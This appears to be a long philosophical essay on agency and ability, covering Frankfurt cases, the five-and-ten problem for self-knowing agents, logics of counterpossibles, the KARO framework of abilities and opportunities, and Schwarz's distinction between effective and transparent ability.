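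The objection therefore works against anyone who claims to have explained possibility in wholly different terms, but it doesn't weaken the four arguments. Their conclusion is that we must count unperformed actions, and we can often tell whether an action was open to someone without being able to define "open". The engineer, for example, doesn't need a definition to find out whether the car could have gone up.

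### Agents that represent no alternatives

The lift controller applies its three rules without computing what would happen if it sent a different signal. Thermostats work the same way, and so do many simple animals, at least much of the time. If such reflex agents can function without representing alternatives, perhaps a theory of agency does not need alternatives either.

In the comments on *Decision theory*, Salamon's outline for a series of essays, one reader proposes to exclude such systems by defining an agent as an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs and then picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. Under this definition, neither a planet nor the lift controller would be an agent, because neither weighs up choices. But a definition can't settle the matter, because a reflex system may behave just as well as one that compares options. A chess program that chose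 each move from a table of rules, without looking ahead, would beat opponents who spend minutes comparing moves if its rules were good enough.

We should separate what an agent has to represent from what a theory has to count. The argument from choosing applies only to agents that choose by comparing. The other arguments still apply to the lift controller. To decide whether its rules are good, the designer has to ask how long passengers would wait if it sent other signals, and an engineer diagnosing a fault does something similar. Some person or process also had to find the chess program's rules, most likely by trying out moves or calculating their results, so the comparisons were made before the game.

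This also suggests one answer to a puzzle that Salamon raises. A system that compares alternatives is still a physical system that goes through a single series of movements, so it is not obvious why it should do better than a system that simply acts. One advantage is that it can deal with situations nobody foresaw. If the building's owner adds a fifth floor, a controller that plans its movements needs only a corrected description of the building, whereas a controller with a table of responses to particular calls needs new entries.

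### Responsibility without alternatives

The argument from diagnosis makes it natural to think that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Harry Frankfurt attacked this principle in 1969. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to interfere unless he has to. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will make Jones decide in favour, for instance by manipulating his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

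The main reply concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. He has to rely on some earlier sign, such as a blush. If the sign guarantees the decision, something fixed the decision before Jones made it, and philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still decide differently after Black has seen it, so he had an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have tried to construct examples that avoid both results, and philosophers still dispute whether any succeeds. Other critics point out that Jones had some alternative even in the original example, since he could at least have begun to decide the other way and forced Black to step in.

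Even if Frankfurt is right, we can't describe his example without counting unperformed actions. To say that Jones could not have done otherwise, we have to consider the other things he might have done and find that Black would block each one. The example does cast doubt on the inference that Jones acted as he did because he could not have done otherwise. He acted because he wanted to, and would have done the same without Black. Similarly, if a man has no wish to ring his friend and his phone happens to be dead, the dead phone is not why he doesn't ring. Diagnosis therefore has to establish both whether there was an obstacle and whether it made any difference.

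### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows a great deal about itself can run into problems when it reasons about the actions it won't take. Vladimir Slepnev, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, models the situation with two short programs. The agent program returns a number that stands for its action. The world program runs the agent and returns a number that stands for how well things turn out. Neither program takes any input, so both outputs are fixed. As *Controlling constant programs* points out, it then looks meaningless to say that the agent controls anything.

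*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes what can go wrong. An agent that cares only about money has to choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. The world program returns the same number as the agent, either 5 or 10. The agent knows its own source code and the world program's. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent returns 5, the world returns *x*, and if the agent returns 10, the world returns *y*". If it finds a proof of such a sentence in which *x* is greater than *y*, it returns 5. Otherwise, it returns 10.

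We would expect it to take the ten dollars. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the five.

The explanation relies on two facts about logic. First, in formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Second, Löb's theorem applies to proof systems that can express claims about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can also prove P. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, the system itself has to prove the "if" sentence, and our believing it from outside the system is not enough.

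Let P be the sentence "if the agent returns 5, the world returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the world returns 0". P causes a problem for the agent.

1. Suppose that P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find it.
2. P gives 5 for taking the five and 0 for taking the ten, so the agent returns 5.
3. The world therefore returns 5, as P requires. The agent does not return 10, so "if the agent returns 10, the world returns 0" is true as well, simply because its "if" part is false.
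4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this too, because the source code of both programs is available to it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
6. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

Each step is correct, and P is true. The agent rejects the ten dollars because it can prove that taking them would yield nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects them. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The error is in the agent's design, which treats the "if" of formal logic as a statement about what *would* happen. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent has not made a logical error that it could discover.

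They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the five dollars when it finds a suitable proof and the ten only by default. We could instead have it look for any proof about what the two actions yield, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. It would then take the ten dollars in this simple world. But if we replace the world program with a more complicated one that always gives the same results, the shortest proof may be spurious.

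Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. To work out how good it would be to take the ten dollars, such an agent divides the probability that it takes them *and* gets a particular result by the probability that it takes them. If it is certain that it won't take them, both probabilities are zero and the division is undefined.

Keeping the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do may not solve the problem, because a small doubt can give it strange expectations. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things too. The agent could keep going left for this reason without ever comparing the paths themselves.

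Another remedy is for the agent to occasionally take each action at random and learn from the results. This works in many cases, as long as the agent can't predict when it is about to do so. But an action may have different effects when the agent takes it routinely. For example, an applicant for a job as a security guard may face an interviewer who can read his character. He might get away with a single random theft, but if he is normally disposed to steal, the interviewer will see this and turn him down.

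An outside observer has none of these difficulties. She can replace the agent with the number 10, run the world program and see that it returns 10. This is the same operation as cutting the lift controller's wire and sending the signal herself, and it shows that taking the ten dollars was an option in the open-choice sense. Demski and Garrabrant remark that someone who does this has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a gap where the agent goes. An agent that is part of the world can't simply observe where that division lies. So the problem concerns how the agent should reason about the option, and is no reason to think that the option wasn't there.

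### Reasoning about the action one will not take

One proposed solution is to give up the idea that there are facts about what would have happened. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* calls this "counterfactual nonrealism". On this view, the agent will take one particular action, and the others seem possible to it only because it hasn't yet worked out which one it will take. Until it has worked this out, it can compare the actions using the "if" of formal logic.

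The agent must then avoid becoming certain too early, or it will act on spurious proofs again. A well-known precaution is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing actions, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it won't take one of them, and if there is, it takes that action. Suppose its proof system could prove "if the agent returns 10, the world returns 0". From the world's source code, it can also prove "if the agent returns 10, the world returns 10". The world can't return both, so the system could prove that the agent doesn't return 10. But then the rule would make the agent return 10, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, and the agent can check every possible proof, it never finds a proof of the misleading sentence. However, no real program can check every possible proof. The rule also makes the agent take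 an action it may have no reason to take, which a hostile environment could punish.

Counterfactual nonrealism has a more basic drawback, which *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* acknowledges. An auditor who has already run the agent's program knows that it took the five dollars. For her, every sentence that begins "if the agent took the ten" is trivially true, so she can't use such sentences to show that it chose badly. The argument from choosing still holds on this view, because the agent compares several actions before it acts. But people usually assess and diagnose an agent afterwards, when they already know what it did.

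*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* recommends letting an agent's source code vary with its policy, the rule that specifies what it does in each situation. Imagine a robot that learns that its source code is "A" and then does X. Later it runs A and confirms that A yields X. If it now asks what would have happened if it had done Y, it seems to be asking about a world in which A yields Y, and no such world is coherent. On the policy view, the robot should instead consider a world in which it does Y because it has a different policy. Its source code would then also be different, say "B", and it would never have learned that its code was A.

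This solves the five-and-ten problem. The agent may prove that its code returns 5, but it can't conclude from this that taking the ten would yield nothing, because if it took the ten it would be running different code. The drawback is that supposing a different action also changes the past. The programmers would have written B instead of A, so what the agent has already seen depends on what it does next.

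A critic in the discussion of the proposal worries about how much it changes. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid ten dollars and going right five. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine a world in which its code goes right despite this experience. The most plausible such world may be very unlike ours, and going right may pay a hundred dollars there. The agent would then go right to get a reward that doesn't exist. The reply is that keeping the code fixed would be stranger still, since we would have to imagine a program that always picks the best option and for which going right is somehow the best. We could also imagine code exactly like A except that it does Y in this one situation. This keeps the changes small, but the programmers would still need some reason to write the exception.

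Philosophers study a more general form of this problem, conditionals with impossible antecedents, which they call *counterpossibles*. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and so presumably could not have been fish. On the standard theory, every counterpossible is true, so "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just the same" are both true. An agent could not use such a theory, because it would imply both that taking the ten dollars would get the agent ten dollars and that it would get the agent nothing.

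In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) reject the standard theory. They compare two sentences about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who could not have squared the circle because nobody can. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. To account for the difference, they allow impossible worlds as well as possible ones. A conditional is true if its second part holds in all the worlds that the model selects for its first part. In the stronger of their two systems, the model must always select at least one world.

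They also distinguish degrees of impossibility. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but we can suppose that it has 50 and still reason by the ordinary laws of logic. Only a supposition that is itself contradictory takes us to worlds where those laws may fail. This would be useful to an agent that wants to suppose something false about its own program without losing the ability to reason. But the model specifies from the start which worlds are selected, so "if I took the ten dollars, I would get nothing" can be false in Huang and Wen's logic, but the logic doesn't give the agent a way to find that out.

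Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that agents need such conditionals less often than it seems. In functional decision theory, an agent considers, for each action, what would happen if its decision algorithm recommended that action. If "its decision algorithm" means whichever algorithm the agent uses in the imagined situation, nothing impossible is involved, because the agent could have used another algorithm. This is close to letting the source code vary with the policy. We have to suppose something impossible only if the phrase means the algorithm the agent actually uses, because we must then imagine that a fixed mathematical function gives a different result.

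According to Kocurek, that reading matters only for an agent that is certain which algorithm it uses and would remain certain even while supposing a different result. Hardly any human is this certain, although he allows that years of therapy or a series of brain scans might make someone so. A program with access to its own source code might well be. For such agents, he suggests that supposing something impossible means reinterpreting the words used to state it. For instance, supposing that whales are fish could mean supposing that "fish" covers whales. Which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context, and he has no general rule for choosing them.

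## What must be in place: body, tools, time and opportunity

The agent that chooses between five and ten dollars only has to return a number, but most actions need much more. To cycle to the library before it closes, a woman needs working legs, a sense of balance, a bicycle, a way out of her house and enough time. If any of these is missing, she can't do it, however well she chooses.

Some of these prerequisites lie in the agent and others in her circumstances. The philosopher Anthony Kenny called the first group abilities and the second opportunities, and van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer follow him in *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*. An ability in this sense consists of physical, mental and moral capacities. An opportunity is often just the absence of obstacles.

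| Prerequisite | Where it lies | A cyclist lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Limbs and strength | In the agent | her leg is broken |
| Trained skill | In the agent | she has never learned to ride |
| A fit state of mind | In the agent | she is asleep, drunk or terrified of traffic |
| Tools | Outside | she has no bicycle |
| Access | Outside | the garage door is locked |
| Time | Outside | the library closes in one minute |
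| No interference | Outside | somebody is waiting to push her off |

"Can" may refer to either group or to both, as J. L. Austin noticed. Kittle (2022) observes in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that "able" is just as flexible. A British citizen is able to apply for a British passport even if he could never fill in the form correctly, because "able" here refers only to his opportunity.

The two groups are not independent. In Kittle's *Abilities to do otherwise*, a man who can jump 1.2 metres on Earth can jump roughly 6.8 metres on the Moon with the same legs. Whether his legs are strong enough for a given jump therefore depends on where he is. Some outside conditions are part of what an action is. Walking needs a fairly hard surface and a downward pull, so an astronaut who swings her legs back and forth while floating in space isn't walking.

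### Narrow and wide, global and local

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes having a skill from being in a state to use it. Kittle illustrates the distinction with Selene and Tom, who are equally good cyclists, but Tom has just finished a bottle of vodka and can hardly stand. Both have the skill to ride, but only Selene has the *narrow ability*, which requires the skill plus the physical and psychological capacity to use it. If Selene is locked in her house without a key, she keeps the narrow ability but loses the *wide ability*, which also requires suitable surroundings.

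Narrow abilities depend only on what the agent is like inside. An exact physical duplicate of Selene, under the same laws of nature, would have the same narrow abilities as Selene even if the duplicate were in a prison cell and Selene were free. Wide abilities are easier to lose because they also depend on the agent's surroundings. Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, describes someone who has what it takes to play the guitar but can't play now because the only guitar is in a closet that won't open, or because a "guitar bully" will tackle him if he reaches for it. The bully removes the wide ability even if the player never reaches for the guitar.

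Whether someone meets these conditions depends little on whether determinism is true. As Clarke points out, people can have working hands and a guitar within reach in a deterministic world. Someone who thinks determinism rules out free will can therefore grant that people have many wide abilities they never use, and deny only that it is ever up to them whether to use those abilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes *global* abilities, which an agent could exercise across a wide range of circumstances, from *local* ones, which she could exercise only in a narrow range. Kittle, who drew the distinction, gives the example of Julian, a frail man whose daughter Ann wants to take him out for coffee and asks whether he can walk or will need the wheelchair. She knows that he would have to walk less than 50 metres on flat ground at each end of the car journey. Julian can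 do that, so he has the local ability she is asking about, though he may be unable to walk down her brother's steep driveway.

A local ability need not be a wide one. Julian can walk short distances on the flat even while he is lying in bed, in the same sense that Selene can ride while she is locked in. But the two distinctions affect each other in practice, because the more local an ability is, the fewer places offer an opportunity to use it. The steep driveway is a good surface for walking, but it gives Julian no opportunity to walk because it isn't flat.

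The terminology is not settled. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, also writes of global and local abilities, but she uses "fully local ability" to mean what someone can do in one exactly specified set of circumstances. In her example, Sally can sing but freezes whenever her aunt is present. Sally therefore has the global ability to sing but lacks the local ability to sing in front of her aunt.

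A mediocre tennis player could beat a grand slam champion who was anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts that this is a real ability, since somebody who has never held a racquet lacks it, but denies that it amounts to the ability to beat a grand slam champion. This is a reply to the objection that everybody can do almost anything if we may build any circumstances we like into an ability. The reply seems right, provided that we always check whether the agent will face the circumstances in the description.

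### The runner who knows how to win

A theory of planning can easily overlook the conditions an agent must meet to be able to act. *A Logic of Capabilities* (van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, 1993) argues that an earlier theory by Robert Moore does this by assuming that an agent who knows what an action is can perform it, whatever her physical or mental condition.

They imagine a man who plans to win the gold medal in the 100 metres at the Olympics. He knows that he will win if he runs fastest, and he knows what running fastest is. They argue that Moore's theory therefore implies he can win. But he also has to be able to run that fast.

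The difficulty with "run fastest" also arises with "run 100 metres in nine and a half seconds", which doesn't depend on how fast the other men run. A defender of Moore can't avoid it, then, by arguing that "run fastest" is not really an action. The runner could study every movement of a faster man's legs and still be unable to make his own legs do the same. He already has all the relevant knowledge, so requiring him to know more can't repair the theory. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer therefore added a separate symbol to the logic for the ability to perform an action.

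### The KARO framework

The same three researchers developed this idea into a framework called KARO, for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. They designed it for artificial agents such as robots and software, and warned that humans probably need a more complicated description. A human example still shows how the parts fit together. Suppose Selene is at home at half past five, her bicycle is unlocked outside the front door, and she wants to return a book to the library, which closes at six. The ride takes 20 minutes.

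1. **Ability.** A*ᵢ*α means that agent *i* has the inner capacities for action α. Selene is sober, healthy and a practised cyclist, so she has the ability to ride to the library. The ability must be reliable, so that she could take the opportunity every time it came up.
2. **Opportunity.** The circumstances must allow the action to be carried through to its end. The door opens, the bicycle works and the road is clear.
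3. **Result.** The formula ⟨do*ᵢ*(α)⟩φ means that agent *i* has the opportunity to do α and that φ will be true afterwards. Here φ is "Selene is at the library before it closes". When the formula is true, the action is *correct* for φ.
4. **Practical possibility.** An agent has the practical possibility of bringing about φ by α if she has the ability to do α and α is correct for φ. In symbols, PracPoss*ᵢ*(α, φ) = A*ᵢ*α ∧ ⟨do*ᵢ*(α)⟩φ, where ∧ means "and".
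5. **Knowledge.** Can*ᵢ*(α, φ) = K*ᵢ*PracPoss*ᵢ*(α, φ), where K*ᵢ* means "agent *i* knows that". Selene knows something if it is true in every situation that she can't tell apart from the actual one. She knows about her fitness, the bicycle, the road and the closing time, so she "can" get to the library by riding.

The framework has a matching "Cannot", which applies when the agent knows that she does *not* have the practical possibility. Many cases fall in between. If Selene doesn't know whether the library closes at 5:45 or 6:00, she neither can nor cannot get there in time, in the technical sense, even though she would make it.

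This "Can" is more demanding than the everyday word. A chess player who could beat an opponent she wrongly thinks too strong has the practical possibility of winning but doesn't satisfy the knowledge clause. Van Linder and colleagues include the clause because nobody should expect an agent to act on a possibility she doesn't know she has. That is a good reason when predicting what she will plan to do, but a weaker one when judging afterwards whether she could have won.

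In their 1993 paper, the three had not yet given opportunity a separate clause. They required instead that whenever an agent is able to perform an action, it is possible for her to carry it out, and they called this a very desirable property. In the later framework they reject it as a general rule because it ties ability too closely to opportunity. A caged lion, for example, is able to eat a zebra even if its keepers never give it the opportunity.

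The lion example raises a new difficulty about actions that would follow one the lion has no opportunity to perform. If we assume that it could do anything after eating the zebra, it has the ability to eat the zebra and then fly to the moon. If we assume that it could do nothing afterwards, it lacks the ability to eat the zebra and then rest. Both results are silly. Van Linder and colleagues work out both versions and point out that practical possibility avoids the problem, since without an opportunity to eat the zebra the lion has no practical possibility of either sequence.

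### A chain of three steps

Now suppose that a lock fastens Selene's bicycle to a fence, and the key is hanging in the kitchen. She can't ride off at once. She can fetch the key, unlock the bicycle and then ride. The framework has a rule for such sequences. Doing α and then β gives her the practical possibility of φ if α gives her the practical possibility of reaching a state in which β gives her the practical possibility of φ:

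PracPoss*ᵢ*(α; β, φ) ↔ PracPoss*ᵢ*(α, PracPoss*ᵢ*(β, φ))

We apply the rule twice for three steps, and it is easiest to work backwards. If fetching the key takes two minutes and unlocking takes one, she has to start riding by 5.40, start unlocking by 5.39 and set off for the kitchen by 5.37. It is half past five, so she can start each step in time. She has no opportunity to ride yet, but the first two steps will create one.

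| What goes wrong | Where the chain breaks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Her brother has taken the key to work | Fetching the key | Opportunity |
| The key on the hook fits a different lock | Unlocking | Opportunity |
| She has hurt her ankle and can hobble but not pedal | Riding | Ability |
| It is already 5.50 | At no step, but she finds the library shut | Result |
| She thinks her brother has the key, though it is on its hook | At no step, but she doesn't set out | Knowledge |

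Someone who knows at the start that a whole chain of actions will work may also no longer know it after the first step. She will still know it if that step is what van Linder and colleagues call *accordant*, which means that if she knew beforehand that something would be true after the step, she knows it is true once she has taken the step. Fetching a key is normally accordant, while swallowing a strong sedative is not.

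Fetching the key is an *enabling action*, one that supplies a prerequisite of a later action. Because of enabling actions, a missing tool sometimes only makes the plan longer. The tennis player without a racquet can't serve now, but if there is a sports shop near the court, she may well be able to serve by four o'clock. Kittle wonders whether "opportunity" should include circumstances that someone could easily get into, and notes that spelling this out would not be trivial. If we give the goal a deadline, we don't have to decide what counts as easy, only whether some chain of actions starting from her current situation would achieve the goal in time.

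Such a chain may not exist even when every prerequisite exists somewhere. If the only key to a shed is inside it, unlocking the door would enable Selene to reach the key, and reaching the key would enable her to unlock the door, but she can't do either first. A chain has to begin with an action whose prerequisites she already has. A chain also fails if an early step uses up something a later step needs, as when she sells the bicycle to pay the locksmith.

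A missing inner prerequisite is sometimes easier to gain than an outside one. Tom will be sober tomorrow, and a beginner can learn to ride in a few weeks, but a key at the bottom of the sea is probably gone for good. An enabling action can also make a goal achievable without restoring the ability that was missing. The man with a truck in his drive can ring a towing firm, which gives him the ability to clear the drive even though he still can't lift a truck.

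KARO handles time less well than the other prerequisites. A plan may contain a loop, such as "while the safe is shut, dial the next number". Van Linder and colleagues say that no agent has the ability to carry out a loop that never ends, because people die and machines break down, but their definitions allow any finite number of rounds. Maisy's loop ends after at most ten billion rounds, so she counts as having the practical possibility of opening the safe by trying every number, and she may even know it. To get the right answer, we have to add her lifespan to the model, so that at some point she has no opportunity to dial again.

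### Too afraid to choose

Someone may have steady hands and a spider within easy reach but be too afraid of spiders even to intend to pick it up. A test based only on what she would do if she chose to would count picking it up as one of her options. This is why Schwarz considers only motives that she could reasonably have. Keith Lehrer's case of a man who can't bring himself to take a red sweet raises the same problem for such tests.

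Vihvelin lists pathological fears with broken bones among the things that can take away a narrow ability. Rogers Albritton's work suggests instead separating psychological from non-psychological ability and saying that the frightened woman has only the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that our ordinary notion of ability seems to include both. That is surely right when the question is whether she can achieve a goal, because she can't move the spider if she lacks either kind. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. Thick gloves help someone with a spider-bite allergy, while a phobia may call for therapy, which is a slow enabling action. If she only wants the spider out of the room, she may need neither, since she may be able to trap it under a glass or ask a neighbour to remove it.

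It is harder to say how strong a fear must be before it removes an option. Schwarz raises this question but doesn't answer it. If mild disgust were enough, nobody could ever be at fault for shirking an unpleasant duty. One possible test is to imagine a case where more is at stake. If she would pick up the spider to save a child, perhaps she could have picked it up all along and merely had too little reason to. But a critic can answer that the emergency *gave* her an ability she didn't have before, much as panic is supposed to give people unusual strength. We would then have learned only that she has a local ability to pick up the spider when a child is in danger, not whether she can do it when there is no emergency.

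A related dispute is whether ordinary intentions can also remove options. Schwarz mentions a case of Holly Goldman's in which a driver unwisely intends to change lanes and supposedly ought to accelerate because she intends to. This treats staying in her lane as unavailable. But she could drop her plan by reconsidering it, whereas the woman with the phobia can't get rid of her fear that way. If determination alone removed options, stubborn people would have fewer duties than others.

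Some philosophers, including Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen, think there are several notions of "ought", each with its own rule about what counts as available. Schwarz suggests that if they are right, there may be several corresponding notions of "can". This would make sense of how we talk to the frightened woman. A friend who wants the spider out of the bath tonight should treat her fear as fixed and fetch a glass, while her therapist, who is thinking about next year, can treat it as something that will change.

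### Deutsch's claim

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch claims that people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid, given the right knowledge. This seems to make most of these prerequisites irrelevant. When he wrote the book, nobody could build a simple nuclear-fusion reactor, but physicists were confident that no law forbids one, so in his view the only obstacle was not knowing how.

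*All Problems Are Solvable*, a transcript from a conversation between Deutsch and the writer Sam Harris, gives the argument for this. If something remained out of reach even with complete knowledge, that would itself be a regularity of nature, and we could explain it by laws of nature. So either the laws rule the thing out or the right knowledge would bring it about.

In the same book, Deutsch applies the claim to any change "to be performed in a given time with given resources". This qualification answers an apparent counterexample, a castaway who knows everything about fusion but can't build a reactor and dies of thirst within a week. No law of nature forbids fusion reactors, but the laws of nature, together with the state of the beach and of the castaway, do rule out building one there alone in a week.

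This answer preserves the claim but makes it much narrower. If a lack of time or materials can make a task impossible, we have to check for both before concluding that only knowledge is missing. The same applies to the Olympic runner. Winning next week's final with the legs he has may be impossible in Deutsch's sense, in which case coaching can't help him do it. Winning a final in eight years is a different task, and knowledge about training might be what he needs for it.

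The phrase "given the right knowledge" also leaves out how long it takes to get the knowledge. Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that nothing except the laws of physics puts an insuperable obstacle in the way of creating knowledge. But an obstacle that isn't insuperable can still take a century to overcome. The claim implies only that Maisy would open the safe if someone gave her the combination, not that she can get the combination before the tragedy happens.

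The claim is most plausible for a community that lasts a very long time, has plenty of energy and raw material, and passes on what it learns. Such a community can carry out very long chains of enabling actions, building tools to build better tools, and no single deadline has to stop it. Deutsch describes human beings in general as factories that can turn anything into anything the laws of nature allow. One reader who commented on *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity* objected that Deutsch's arguments would still hold if half the world died, as long as some survivors could read instructions etched on steel cards. Another reader called this a gross misinterpretation. Even on a kinder reading of Deutsch, what humanity can eventually do may not help a particular person. A patient with a year to live can't be cured by a treatment that will take fifty years to discover, even though the treatment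 breaks no law of nature.

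## Knowing of the action and of what it would bring about

Maisy needs only ten digits that whoever set the lock presumably knows, unlike a patient whose cure nobody has discovered yet. Schwarz remarks that people in her position have the skill and the opportunity and lack only information. An agent can lack information in at least three ways.

She may be unaware that such an action exists, like the hotel guest who has never thought of pressing 9 for an outside line.

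A person may be aware of an action but have no description of it that she can carry out. Suppose a woman wants to make a baby laugh and knows that wiggling her ears would do it. Her ear muscles work, but she doesn't know how to move them, so she can't follow the instruction "wiggle your ears".

A person may know of an action that she could easily carry out but not know that it would achieve her goal. For example, a cook's pan of oil catches fire while the lid is next to the stove. He could smother the flames by putting the lid on, but he thinks this would make no difference and runs for help.

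They need different remedies. Mentioning the key to the guest is a start, the woman may have to practise in front of a mirror, and the cook needs to be told what a lid does to a fire. Maisy has two descriptions of the same action and can't connect them. She knows that dialling the right combination would open the safe, but she can't act on that description. She can dial 448-961-5237, but she doesn't know that this number opens the safe. She needs a single description that she can carry out and that she knows would get her what she wants.

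### Effective and transparent ability

Schwarz calls the weaker reading of "Maisy can open the safe" *effective* and the stronger one *transparent*. His Analysis 1 defines both for an agent facing a particular choice. An agent's *volitional state* is the intention, or all-things-considered desire, that her deliberation produces. A variation of this state is *available* if she could reasonably have had it. An act φ is *under her volitional control* if some available variation would cause her to perform it.

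- An agent can φ effectively if and only if some available variation of her volitional state would cause her to φ.
- An agent can φ transparently if and only if there is an available variation V such that (i) V would cause her to φ, and (ii) she knows that, provided φing is under her volitional control, V would cause her to φ.

Effective ability is therefore the same as volitional control, and transparent ability adds knowledge. In Maisy's case, V is the intention to dial 448-961-5237. This intention would cause her to open the safe, so she has the effective ability to open it. But she can't pick it out from the ten billion others she could form, so she lacks the transparent ability. She still lacks it even if the people discussing her know the number. Schwarz points out that "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" is, on its most natural reading, just as false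 as "Maisy can open the safe".

His next example is Cyril, who doesn't know the first ten digits of π. Cyril can utter digits in any order he likes, and intending to say "3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3" would cause him to recite the first ten digits of π. So he can recite them effectively but not transparently.

Cyril can recite the sequence but can't recite the first ten digits of π, and the difference has to come from what he knows about the act. In every possible world, anyone who recites that sequence also recites the first ten digits of π, so if all that mattered were which acts he performs in which worlds, he could do both or neither. Considering different possible worlds for the two claims might seem to explain why Maisy can dial the number but can't open the safe, but only because the lock could have had a different combination. How strictly we hold someone to his present knowledge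 varies with the conversation. Someone asked to recite the digits for a video might quite properly answer, "Sure. What are they?"

Charley, the pianist, would play Eddie's favourite piece if he intended to play the *Moonlight Sonata*, so he can play it effectively. He can't do so transparently, because he doesn't know that he would need this intention. We can bring out the true reading by saying "Eddie's favourite piece is something Charley can play", which first identifies the piece and then says that he can play it. Schwarz doubts that the whole ambiguity comes from where a description stands in the sentence, since "Maisy can open the safe" is ambiguous in the same way and contains no suitable description to move.

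The stronger reading isn't always the natural one. People who say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds mean that he can do something that amounts to this, not that he can decide on exactly that time and then run it.

### The unlocked room

The definition includes the words "provided φing is under her volitional control" to account for people who underestimate themselves. Schwarz imagines Dotty, who is alone in a room with one door. The door is unlocked, but she has good reasons to believe it is locked. She can clearly open it, simply by deciding to. Yet she doesn't know that deciding to open the door would cause her to open it, because she thinks no decision of hers would open it. If the definition required this knowledge unconditionally, Dotty would be in the same position as Maisy.

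With the proviso, she only has to know that *if* she can open the door, deciding to open it would be enough. She knows this because, like most people, she knows how doors work. If someone told her that she could get out, she would need no further instructions, whereas telling Maisy that she could open the safe would not help her.

Dotty would lose her transparent ability if the room were slightly different. Suppose it has three doors, and she believes that all of them are locked when one is not. She can't try them in turn, because touching a locked door would set off an alarm and lock the unlocked one. Even if she learned that she could leave, she wouldn't know which door to try, so she could get out only by luck.

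The proviso may be too generous in other cases. Suppose the *Moonlight Sonata* is the only piece Charley can play. He then knows that if he can play Eddie's favourite piece, he would do it by playing the sonata, so by Analysis 1 he can play Eddie's favourite transparently. This sounds wrong if he has no reason to think Eddie likes the sonata. A defender of the analysis can reply that if someone who knew both men asked Charley to play Eddie's favourite, he could work out which piece she meant. So the result is acceptable as an account of which requests Charley could follow, but it describes poorly what he knows about Eddie.

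### Which sense fits "ought"

Schwarz wants an account of "can" that picks out the acts that are candidates for what someone ought to do. He argues that this requires the transparent sense of the word.

1. "Ought" implies "can", and it also implies "can't do better". If a better act were open to the agent, then that is what she ought to do.
2. If effective ability were enough, Maisy ought therefore to open the safe, since nothing else she could do would be nearly as good.
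3. But saying that someone ought to do something is closely connected with advising her to do it, and advice makes sense only if she has some idea how to follow it.
4. Maisy has no idea how to follow the advice "open the safe". So it isn't true that she ought to open it, and the relevant sense of "can" must include knowing what one would have to do.

One could resist this by holding that Maisy ought to open the safe but is blameless if she doesn't. Similarly, a doctor who gives the drug that all the evidence recommends is not to blame if it harms the patient, even if we say afterwards that she ought to have given another. Schwarz finds the suggestion counterintuitive in Maisy's case and objects that it ignores the role of "ought" in guiding action. He adds that someone who accepts it could still use much of his account by connecting the transparent "can" with blame instead of duty.

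Schwarz and his critic disagree less than they seem to. Schwarz allows that in light of all the facts, including those Maisy doesn't know, perhaps she ought to dial 448-961-5237. If dialling and opening are a single action, as Anscombe and Davidson held, then he and his critic agree about which action that is, and disagree only about whether she has a duty to do it described as opening the safe. He even thinks that "ought" has a weak reading, matching the effective "can", on which "Maisy ought to open the safe" would be true if some code of rules required her to dial that number. His critic can say that she means "ought" in this sense, but then she has to accept that such a duty gives Maisy no guidance.

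### Carbon copies, marksmen and a ski instructor

Knowing how to go about something is different from knowing that one will succeed. Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies at once. The man isn't confident that the pressure is reaching the last sheet. Davidson thought that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is. This counts against a tradition, going back to Anscombe, which holds that someone who does a thing intentionally knows without observation that she is doing it.

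Although Analysis 1 requires knowledge, its proviso keeps it from excluding this man. He doesn't know that pressing hard will produce ten copies, but he does know that if he can produce ten copies at all, pressing hard is the way to do it. If the pressure is in fact enough, he can make the ten copies transparently.

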